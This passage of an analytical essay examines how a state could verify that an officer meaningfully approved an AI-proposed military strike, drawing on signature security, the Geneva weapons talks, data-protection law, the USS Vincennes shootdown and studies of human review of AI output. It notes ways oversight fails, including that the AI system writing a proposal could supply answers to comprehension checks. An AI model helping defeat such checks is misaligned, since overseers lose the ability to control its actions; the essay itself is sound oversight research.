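The appeal court vacated the judgment in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, and nobody had sent the lenders the advance notice that the loan agreement required for early repayment. The appeal did not change the findings about what the three approvers believed, and both courts treated the payment as an accident. The best clues to that accident were outside the approval procedure. Similarly, if a strike made no military sense, that could tell a verifier more about whether the operator meant to approve it than another signature would.

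### What is displayed and what is signed

One technical safeguard for assent is the requirement that a signature cover exactly the data the signer was shown. Paper mostly meets this requirement. Someone signing by hand has the document in front of them, as Reed notes, while an electronic document is a set of numbers that nobody can see, and the screen shows only a copy. According to the lecture slides *Digital Signature Legislation*, a pen-and-ink signature implies that the signer at least saw the document, while a digital one implies that "something, somewhere performed a mathematical operation on some data".

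Software on the officer's console displays the proposal's file as text and separately sends a hash of a file to the device that holds the key. The signature does not prove that the two files were the same. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its approvers signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens.

To meet the requirement, the device that holds the key should have its own display. It would receive the proposal, show the text, compute the hash from that same data, and sign only when the officer confirmed on the device itself. The proposal would also need a format that looks the same on every machine. If it contained a link to a live map, the hash would cover the link but not the map, which could change after signing. The console would have to save the map as a fixed image and include it in the signed data.

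In Ganesan's design for AI agents, the owner sees only a summary of what the passkey signs, so the owner assents to the details only if the summary is faithful. A later English judgment, reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex, concerned an inaccurate summary of a dry cleaner's form. The form excluded all liability for damage, but the shop assistant had mentioned only certain risks, including damage to beads and sequins. The judge called this an innocent misrepresentation, which is one of the exceptions Scrutton allowed.

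The request for a signature needs the same care as the text above it. *Digital Signature Legislation* goes through several attempts at a signing prompt. If the box begins "Warning!" and has an "OK" button, the signer's lawyer can argue that the client was only acknowledging a warning. If the "Sign" button sits where "Cancel" usually does, the lawyer can argue that she thought she was canceling. A better prompt has the signer acknowledge that clicking "Sign" creates an agreement, though the slides suggest that even this may be open to challenge. The last attempt adds that the system must also preserve the prompt and the click as evidence. On the officer's console, the button should carry words such as "I approve this strike", and the signature should cover those words as well as the proposal.

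With such a console, the verifier could rule out that the officer mistook the key touch for a login, or at least that the mistake was excusable. The record would tie the approval to a particular text, shown on a display that the officer had to use to sign. It would not prove that the officer read or understood the text.

The requirement does not extend to what the text will cause. Ravi and Raj had the true instruction on their screens, with one field redirected and two left alone, and Flexcube did exactly what that instruction meant, but they were mistaken about its effect. A strike proposal could likewise give the correct coordinates and building number from a target list. If the officer does not know that families are sheltering in the basement, the officer intends to strike building 4417 but not a shelter, even though every word on the display matches what the key signed.

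## What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners, governments and courts have argued since 2013 about when an officer who approves a strike also controls it. Their definitions overlap enough to produce a list of conditions.

### How the term developed

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British group that campaigns on weapons. Its 2013 paper on British policy, *Killer Robots*, called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Supporters at first left the details open, which made the phrase easier to agree on.

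In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, tried to explain to delegates at UN talks in Geneva what meaningful human control requires. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. An officer who signs a proposal after reading only its first paragraph comes close to this description, even if the signature is valid.

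Roff and Moyes thought control depended on four things. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the place where it will operate. Someone has to act while that information is current and be able to intervene in time if things change. Identifiable people must answer for what happens. If the officer signs at 14:03, a family enters the building at 14:05 and the aircraft is due to strike at 14:10, even a careful approval is out of date, and control depends on whether anyone can see the family and call the aircraft back.

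Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had offered a shorter list in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for a Washington research institute. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. It also requires design, testing and training that make effective control possible. A state could document the testing and training with certificates, but whether a decision is informed and conscious depends on the operator's state of mind.

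The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted an account that would also cover machines such as self-driving cars. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions, tracking and tracing.

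A system satisfies tracking if its behavior responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the officer wants to spare civilians. The aircraft tracks that reason if it would hold its fire on detecting children in the courtyard. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances, and the record of a single strike provides very little evidence of that.

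Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A signed strike may fail this condition if the officer does not know how the AI system picks targets and the engineers who do know consider each strike the officer's responsibility, not theirs.

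Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so an aircraft could in principle satisfy both without that approval. This is a problem for the view that operators exercise control by signing.

### Control or judgment

The United States had its own phrase before Article 36 published its paper. A Defense Department directive of November 2012 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

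The US government may be moving away from even this phrase. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Defense Department memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that at the Geneva talks in March, American delegates refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought the new phrase too weak to protect civilians.

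Most supporters of a binding treaty prefer "control". Brazil, Ireland and several African states want safeguards that ensure meaningful human control, while opponents want more flexibility, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. On November 18, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, still used "meaningful human control" in the title of a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia accepts human control as part of complying with the law, but its delegate said that states should choose its forms and methods. A rival trying to verify that control would then have no common standard to apply.

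"Judgment" and "control" differ in substance as well as in politics. An officer may study a proposal carefully but have no control over the strike, because the aircraft is already committed and a refusal would change nothing. Another officer may be able to stop every strike with one key but approve them all unread, which is a kind of control without judgment. A rule that reserves grave acts for human decision seems to need both. Taken alone, "judgment", the American term, is closer to what a signature cannot prove, because judgment happens in a person's mind. "Good faith" would make the standard even more subjective, because an officer can sincerely approve a strike after seeing almost none of the evidence.

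### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

The group's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE 2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved this phrase from the part of the text about existing law to the part about autonomous weapons. If existing law already requires human judgment and control, every state must provide them now, whereas a new requirement would bind only the states that accept it.

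By July, paragraph 36 of the draft contained four specific measures for putting human judgment and control into practice. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that level of detail and asked them to retain a requirement that the weapons' targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable.

On September 3, the day before the group's deadline, the chair circulated a revised text that changed the wording on whether people understand what these weapons will do. According to the transcript on the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) page, he explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new wording would ensure only that this "can be understood". The change replaced a requirement about what people understand with one about the weapon and the information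 that comes with it. A state can test whether trained officers are able to understand a weapon, but it can't test in the same way whether the officer on duty understood it at 14:03.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The chair presented it the following week and said it included a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specified how people exercise them (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Turkey's delegate had also spoken of "control and human judgment" shortly before the adoption. With the words in that order, "human" arguably describes only the judgment, so a state might claim that a machine could supply the control. The delegate added, according to the United Nations transcript, that Turkey did not read the phrase as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant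 direct control.

The last-minute changes went beyond word order. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which relays the same report, adds that diplomats from the two countries made these edits during the final 15 hours and also deleted wording about "predictable and reliable" operation. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate complained openly that "a few delegations" had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone.

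The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. More than 100 states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. After an all-night session that ended on November 21, they settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, who spoke to AFP. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s assessment that the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations". For now, two rival states that agree on "a human decision" would have to write their own binding definition of it, because the Geneva talks have not produced one.

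### Tests from civilian law

Lawmakers and courts have gone further with less deadly decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing". *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), from the EU's data protection authorities, explains that a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee routinely apply the computer's output without any real influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

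The ride-hailing company Uber had to defend its procedure against this standard after it closed several drivers' accounts that its software had flagged for signs of fraud. Uber maintained that specialists on a risk team had examined each case and made the decisions, and that at least two of them had to agree. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act.

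Uber had not told the appeal court what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Two signatures on each decision would not have filled these gaps, because they would have shown only that two employees took part, which Uber had already said. The ruling does not establish that the reviewers were careless, and some may have studied the files closely. Uber lost because it did not produce enough of the evidence it had about its own staff.

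The same burden of proof would suit verification of the officer's strike, since the operating state also holds nearly all the evidence. To persuade a rival, the state would have to provide evidence of its officers' training and the inquiries they made, as well as the log.

Companies can also split a decision so that the human part comes after the real choice. Later in 2023 the EU's highest court considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. There is a similar doubt about where the decision happens when officers almost always follow an AI system's strike recommendations, although they may do so because the recommendations are sound.

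Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. Ministers can also specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Because the Act relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions, the definition mainly determines who receives safeguards such as the right to contest a decision and obtain human intervention.

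Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, for uses such as hiring and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses. The Act exempts military systems.

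Like the revised Geneva text, Article 14 mostly concerns what a person *can* understand and do, and leaves open whether the person did so in a given case. The data protection rules come closer to the individual decision, but they protect people who can complain afterward, and a complaint that can restore a wrongly dismissed driver's account cannot undo a strike.

### Seven conditions

Together, these definitions and tests set seven requirements, applied here to the officer's strike. The requirements concern the officer's mind, the console interface, the organization around the officer, and the system that carries out the strike.

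| Condition | What it requires | Where the fact lies |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The console presents what bears on the strike, including doubts and gaps in the intelligence | Interface |
| Understanding | The officer grasps the target, the evidence, the likely effects and the system's limits | Mind |
| Time | The officer has long enough for this decision, given the others in the queue | Organization |
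| Weighing | The officer compares the reasons for and against the strike and its alternatives | Mind |
| Authority to refuse | The officer may say no without needing permission or fearing punishment | Organization |
| Effect on the outcome | The aircraft strikes only if the officer approves, and a refusal stops it | System |
| Answerability | A known person must explain the decision and can face consequences for it | Organization |

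The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. The console might not show the families in the basement because of its layout, or because an analyst never entered the report about them, and the second is the organization's failure. Responsibility for time is also split, because the organization decides how much the officer gets and the officer decides how much of it to use. None of the definitions lists time to think as a separate element, and when Roff and Moyes ask for "timely" action, they mean acting before the information is out of date. Thinking time is on the list because nobody can absorb and weigh 1,200 words without it.

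The rule exists to secure understanding and weighing, the only two conditions that are facts about the officer's mind. Information and time make them possible, and authority and effect let them change the outcome. An organization could therefore meet every condition except weighing and have an officer who signs without thinking. An inspector who checked only the console, the staffing and the software would report no problem.

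The authority to refuse a strike is easily confused with the effect of refusing. Suppose the officer's commander welcomes refusals and has never punished one, but the software sends each refused proposal to the next free officer until somebody signs. The officer has full authority to refuse, but the refusal has almost no effect. In the reverse case, one officer's refusal would stop the strike for good, but officers who refuse lose their posts. Harold Hering's launch crews were roughly in this second position.

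Answerability differs from the other requirements because an organization can hold someone responsible who had no control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. On that view, answerability depends on control and cannot help create it. Roff and Moyes make a reasonable case for keeping it on the list anyway, because people who expect to face consequences have a motive to take care beforehand. But it should never make up for a shortfall in the other requirements.

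Most of the conditions also come in degrees, and the definitions don't say how much is enough. Roff and Moyes expected this and thought drawing the line would be a political choice. The two states could agree, for instance, that an officer should have at least ten minutes and see the three best reasons against the strike. Those numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the states could debate them before a strike killed anyone.

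### Whether approval is the right place to look

A military engineer might object that this focus on the officer at the console is misplaced. By the time the officer sees a proposal, other people have chosen and tested the weapon, limited where it may fly, listed the kinds of target it may attack and decided which intelligence it receives. Those choices determine most of what can happen. The officer's approval adds a few seconds of attention from a tired person who knows less than the designers did. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because the crew would have no time to approve each shot. The crew controls the gun by deciding when to switch it on.

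Two parts of the earlier discussion support the objection. Tracking depends mainly on design, and an aircraft that reliably holds fire near children may respond to human reasons better than a hurried officer. Turkey also recorded its understanding that the September report does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being".

Roff and Moyes agree that control begins in design and training but argue that it cannot end there. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a person must apply legal judgment to each attack. An order from a general or a headquarters to destroy the enemy's vehicles would not be enough. Their practical reason is that a commander is less able to predict the outcome as the weapon covers a wider area for a longer time.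 Neither a designer nor a general setting limits in the morning could have known that families would take shelter under building 4417 that afternoon.

Their weak point is that they rely on the "attack" as their unit. As they acknowledge, one attack may include many uses of force against many targets, and nobody has settled how far apart in distance or time these may be. A state could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack and claim that a person had approved it. The Geneva group's chair suggested a better boundary when he explained that by a "specific group of targets" the experts meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined, such as a particular formation they had identified. If the people name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is still choosing the targets.

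Suppose an officer studies one radar station for an hour, confirms that the desert around it is empty, and authorizes the aircraft to destroy it at any time before 18:00. That officer has probably met all seven conditions without approving the exact moment of the strike. An officer who signs a mandate for a whole shift's strikes has understood and weighed a policy, perhaps carefully, but without knowing what any single strike would hit.

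So the objection shows that control need not happen at the last second, and that a signature at that point is not enough. Approvals still need to be examined, because somebody also approved the limits. If a state claims that it exercised control by setting the limits, the same questions about information, understanding and authority apply to the person who set them, and so does the question of how much that person could foresee. The record of that earlier approval may again contain only a key, a hash and a time.

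## Information displayed and information understood

A state could also record the information behind an approval. Such a record is relevant to two of the seven conditions, information and understanding, which people often confuse when they say that the officer "had the information".

Suppose that at 13:20 an analyst files a report of families sheltering in the basement of building 4417, and at 14:03 the officer approves the strike. If the state later says that the officer had the report, it could mean any of these:

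1. The report was available somewhere in the state's databases.
2. The console displayed it.
3. The officer looked at it.
4. The officer understood it, and so realized that the strike would probably kill those families.

The report can get lost at any step. The software might leave it out of the proposal or put it on a page that the officer never opens. The officer might overlook the line while searching for something else, or read "civ. rep. 4417-B" without knowing that B stands for basement. The officer can also understand the danger without the console displaying anything, if a colleague telephones to warn about the families.

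### What a record can hold at each step

To document what was available, the console can save the version numbers of the databases and the AI model, and a hash of the data they held when the system wrote the proposal. If the state later hands over the data, the verifier can check that nobody has edited it and see whether the 13:20 report had arrived by then. The saved data would also include the system's uncertainty, so if the system put the chance of finding a launcher in the building at 70 percent, the verifier can ask whether the screen showed that figure.

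The best evidence of what the console displayed is a hash of the rendered screen rather than of the underlying file, because the console may cut off the last column of a wide table or hide a warning behind another window. If the console saved an image at every change, the images would also show how far the officer scrolled and which pages the officer never opened. The state could give the verifier the hashes immediately and keep the images secret until an inquiry.

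Such images record what the computer sent to the monitor, so they can't show that anyone was sitting in front of it, that the information was true, or that whoever selected the information did so fairly.

An eye tracker, a camera that estimates where a person is looking, can provide evidence that an officer looked at the information displayed. To test understanding, the console can display questions about the strike and record the officer's answers, or an examiner can ask the officer to explain the strike without help. Few real approvals come with such evidence, but one disaster left a detailed record of what was on the screens.

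### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, and had taken off while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

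The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft's position and altitude second by second, along with the buttons the operators pressed. When an operator selected an aircraft, a small readout on the console gave its course, speed and altitude. Investigators could therefore reconstruct who had which numbers in front of them at each moment.

The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily. It was at about 11,000 feet when 15 nautical miles away, at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship, and at 13,500 feet when the missile hit. Yet in the last half minute before the decision, the tactical information coordinator reported over the ship's internal circuit that the airliner was descending. Three other crew members supported him, though they may not have reached that belief independently.

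The investigation offered two explanations for why the tapes and the testimony disagreed. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, called in by the investigators, suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. His certainty had started when another operator briefly received a military identification code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still set to listen there. The more mundane explanation is that the coordinator misread the falling range as altitude, or called out range numbers without labeling them and listeners took them for altitude. The investigators did not choose between these explanations.

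The tapes recorded only what was displayed, so they can't settle the question either. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading his altitude display, because it would have shown the opposite of what he reported. But the tapes don't show whether he never looked at the number or looked and took in something else. An eye tracker might have shown investigators whether he looked.

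The officer who advised Rogers on air defense had an altitude readout directly in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", by which he meant colleagues he thought reliable. Rogers relied on this officer. The correct altitude was available on the ship, but the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

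The crew also had the airline schedule. *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, recounts that a sailor checked it and reported no flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was running late. A log entry showing that someone had consulted the schedule would have counted in the crew's favor. One officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. Like a click on an "acknowledge" button, the gesture shows that he received the message but not how he interpreted it.

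Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one fact would have decided the outcome, given how little time was left and how much else looked threatening. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Whichever view is right, several people approved or recommended an attack while believing something that the equipment in front of them contradicted.

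The ship's tapes were most valuable after the shootdown. The ship's report to its commanders gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's first public account had the aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Investigators traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading that the system displayed 33 seconds after the missile hit, while the airliner was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, an inquiry would have relied on honest but mistaken witnesses. If a verifier interviewed our officer a month after the strike, the officer could misremember in the same way.

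### Looking without seeing

An eye tracker would add evidence about the third step, but people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, though an eye tracker recorded that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

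Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The radiologists were not careless, because they were concentrating on nodules, and a gorilla is no part of a radiologist's job. The same thing can happen when the unexpected object is relevant to the job, as civilians are to an officer's. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes later studies in which radiologists searching for something else missed medically important objects, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find others. An officer checking that a launcher is really there has a similarly narrow task, and could look at a line about the basement without registering it.

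Eye tracking has another weakness when an AI system explains its proposals. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of planners who received AI advice on staff rosters. Explanations drew the planners' gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding on. The planners valued the explanations but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice. The study suggests that the explanations replaced independent checking. Similarly, an officer who looks for a long time at the AI system's reasons might appear diligent in the log while spending less time on the image of the building.

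### What people understand after signing a consent form

Medical research provides the largest body of evidence on how well people understand what they formally agree to. Before joining a clinical trial, a patient normally has the study explained and then signs a consent form. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood afterwards.

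| What participants were asked about | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| Their freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Random assignment to treatments | 52.1% |

Roughly one participant in four did not know they could leave the study, which is probably the most important fact on the consent form. The proportions who understood had not increased over 30 years. Understanding also varied widely. In the studies that *The reality of informed consent* reviews, the share who understood that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6 to 96 percent, and one study found 85 percent among urban participants but 21 percent among rural ones. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 27 percent of participants in a survey in a conflict-affected part of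 Ethiopia knew they could withdraw.

These figures probably overstate how many people signed without understanding. Some researchers tested participants immediately, but others waited months, and those running the largest study, with 1,789 people, waited until about five years after the trial. Some of those people must have understood and then forgotten. Officers, unlike patients, should also be trained for the decision, so the percentages should not be applied to strikes. But they show that people who sign after a proper explanation have often missed an essential point.

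The results also depend on how researchers ask. On average, 67.0 percent of participants understood the risks, but only 54.9 percent could name at least one. Different studies contributed to the two averages, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is expected, because a patient can correctly tick "yes, there are risks" without being able to name one.

Asking people to explain a procedure in their own words, which clinicians call teach-back, goes further. If a trial gives half its patients a placebo, a patient who says "they'll give me the new drug" has a misunderstanding that a tick box would not have detected. The clinician can then correct it before the patient signs. This correction helps the patient, and would help the officer too, but it also changes the understanding being measured. A commander who wanted to know how well officers normally understand proposals would therefore need to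 test some officers without correcting them first.

### Tests of people who review AI recommendations

The officer's task is closer to that of a manager who reviews an AI system's recommendations. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) tested 410 human resources managers in Germany on a dashboard that used AI to rank job applicants. Every manager first saw a plain version, then one of three versions, chosen at random, with an added explanation: the features that mattered most to the ranking, the changes that would have altered it, or the general criteria behind it.

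The managers rated how understandable, trustworthy and useful each version was, and judged five statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills." They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell". Random guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average.

Explaining the general criteria raised the managers' average rating of the dashboard from 2.85 to 3.11 but lowered the number of correct answers. Kalff and Simbeck grouped the managers by how much they said they knew about AI. The average score fell from 2.73 to 2.17 in the low group, from 2.68 to 2.20 in the middle group, and from 2.48 to 2.04 in the high group. After the explanation, all three groups did only slightly better than chance.

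The other explanations did little better. Only managers who rated their own knowledge highly and saw the most important features clearly improved, with their average rising from 1.98 to 3.35. Kalff and Simbeck are suspicious of this result because that group had started unusually low. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so tired or bored managers may have answered less carefully the second time. That could explain some of the decline, but not why the ratings rose.

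*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and that their trust in the system rose with those ratings. If the officer's console ended with a box labelled "I have understood this proposal", a good explanation could make the officer more willing to tick it, whether or not the officer had understood more.

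People sometimes notice that they have not understood. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited the code directly, so they mainly gave instructions and accepted or rejected its changes. The others used a chatbot that offered only general snippets, so they wrote the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without being able to look at it.

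The students with the agent built better games more quickly but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, conventionally a large effect. They had access to a list of every change and a summary of the agent's work. Those who let the software accept edits automatically tended to understand less. The students also reported understanding less with the agent but still preferred it.

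This bears on the officer, who reviews a case written by an AI system, but half of the questions tested whether students could recognize pieces of their code. The disadvantage did not hold up for questions about what would happen if part of the code changed, which are closest to what an officer needs to know. Explanations can also help with one kind of understanding and not another. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave ranges of values helped people judge the true price of something after seeing the AI's estimate, but did not help them predict that estimate. The officer needs to understand the strike and to know enough about the system to recognize when it is likely to be wrong.

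None of these participants was deciding whether to kill anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for relying on mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures, and the criticism applies here. An officer might concentrate better because the stakes are real, or worse because of fatigue and fear, as may have happened on the *Vincennes*.

### Questions for the officer

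A console could ask the officer a few questions before it accepts a signature. Asking for a simple detail, such as the building's number, would test only whether the officer could find it on the page. Better questions require the officer to apply the information. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked people about an AI system that scores credit applicants, using applicants they had not seen before. One question was whether the score would go up or down if a particular factor increased and the others stayed the same. Similarly, the console might ask the officer, "If the launcher left at 13:50, what would this strike destroy?" or "Which single report, if false, would remove the case for this strike?"

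Chance is easy to rule out, because an officer who guessed on five questions with three possible answers each would get them all right about once in 243 attempts. Coaching is harder to rule out. If the questions rarely change, officers will learn the answers, and the AI system that wrote the proposal could also supply them. The operating state runs the console, so it could write questions that nobody fails. Questions about the particular strike would be harder to rehearse, but somebody would have to write them correctly within minutes.

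Asking for an oral explanation gives people fewer hints. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) asked people to explain what an AI agent had done to a spreadsheet and why, and scored each explanation by counting such things as the steps, reasons, specific cells and agent errors it mentioned. A talkative person might score well on this count, but someone who names an error the agent made has looked beyond its summary.

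*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes making such explanations a condition of continuing work. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research that AI had helped to produce, and the people responsible would have to explain them without AI assistance, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they failed, that work would stop until they could show that they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Their scheme requires only that the people responsible understand the work collectively, which seems reasonable for a large research project but would not be enough for a treaty that required one officer to understand a strike.

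They propose the audits for AI companies and do not report having run one. In a similar audit under the treaty, an examiner might choose one strike in twenty at random and question the officer the same day, with the saved screens available for comparison. Sampling would leave most approvals uninterrupted. But a good result would mostly be evidence about how officers usually work, and the officer in a sampled case could study the file between signing and being questioned.

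### Which entries can refute understanding

Understanding normally requires several steps to succeed, so failure at one can be strong evidence that the operator did not understand. Success at one step does not show that the later steps also succeeded.

| Entry in the record | Result that counts against understanding | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model versions | The 13:20 report had not reached the system | Whether the console displayed it |
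| Images of the screen | The report never appeared | Whether the officer looked |
| Pages opened | The only page with the report stayed closed | Whether the officer read the open page |
| Eye tracking | The officer's gaze never reached the report | Whether the officer noticed or grasped it |
| Answers to questions | The officer says the building is empty | Whether the officer guessed or had coaching |
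| The officer's own statement | "I did not understand the annex" | Whether a claim to have understood is true |

The gorilla study allows a rough estimate of how much eye tracking can show about understanding. Of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla, 12 had looked at it, so we can assume that 60 percent of officers who fail to grasp the report about the families also looked at it. We can also assume that 95 percent of officers who grasp the report looked at it, and the rest heard of it some other way. If the verifier initially gives the officer a 50 percent chance of having understood, a recorded look raises that to only about 61 percent, while a record of no look lowers it to about 11 percent. The shares will differ on a real console, but as long as people often look without taking things in, a look should remain weaker evidence that the officer understood than no look is that the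 officer didn't.

The first four kinds of negative evidence depend on the officer having had no other source. The state could reply that an intelligence officer phoned about the basement, and a record of the console alone could not disprove this. The record would also have to include calls and conversations, unless the two states agreed that information outside it does not count.

A wrong answer is more direct evidence, since it concerns what the officer believes rather than how the information arrived. It can still mislead if the question was ambiguous or the officer pressed the wrong key, so the console should let the officer explain. An admission of not understanding is also strong evidence, because the officer has little reason to invent it. Almost half of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described understanding their AI agents' behavior only partly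 or not at all. Officers are less likely to admit this to a commander, so a log without such admissions is weak evidence that they understand.

The most persuasive positive entry would be the officer's own explanation, given before signing, that identified something true and important missing from the AI system's summary. An officer who says "the launcher may have gone, because the last image is from noon" has probably understood that part of the proposal. The same officer could still have missed the families in the basement, so the explanation is evidence of understanding only on the points it covers.

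## Time spent on a decision

The log's only evidence of whether the officer read the proposal is the 48 seconds between opening it and signing it. An interval too short for reading the whole text can show that nobody read all of it in that time. Even a long interval doesn't prove the officer read it, because an officer can have a file open for ten minutes while thinking about something else.

### How fast anyone can read

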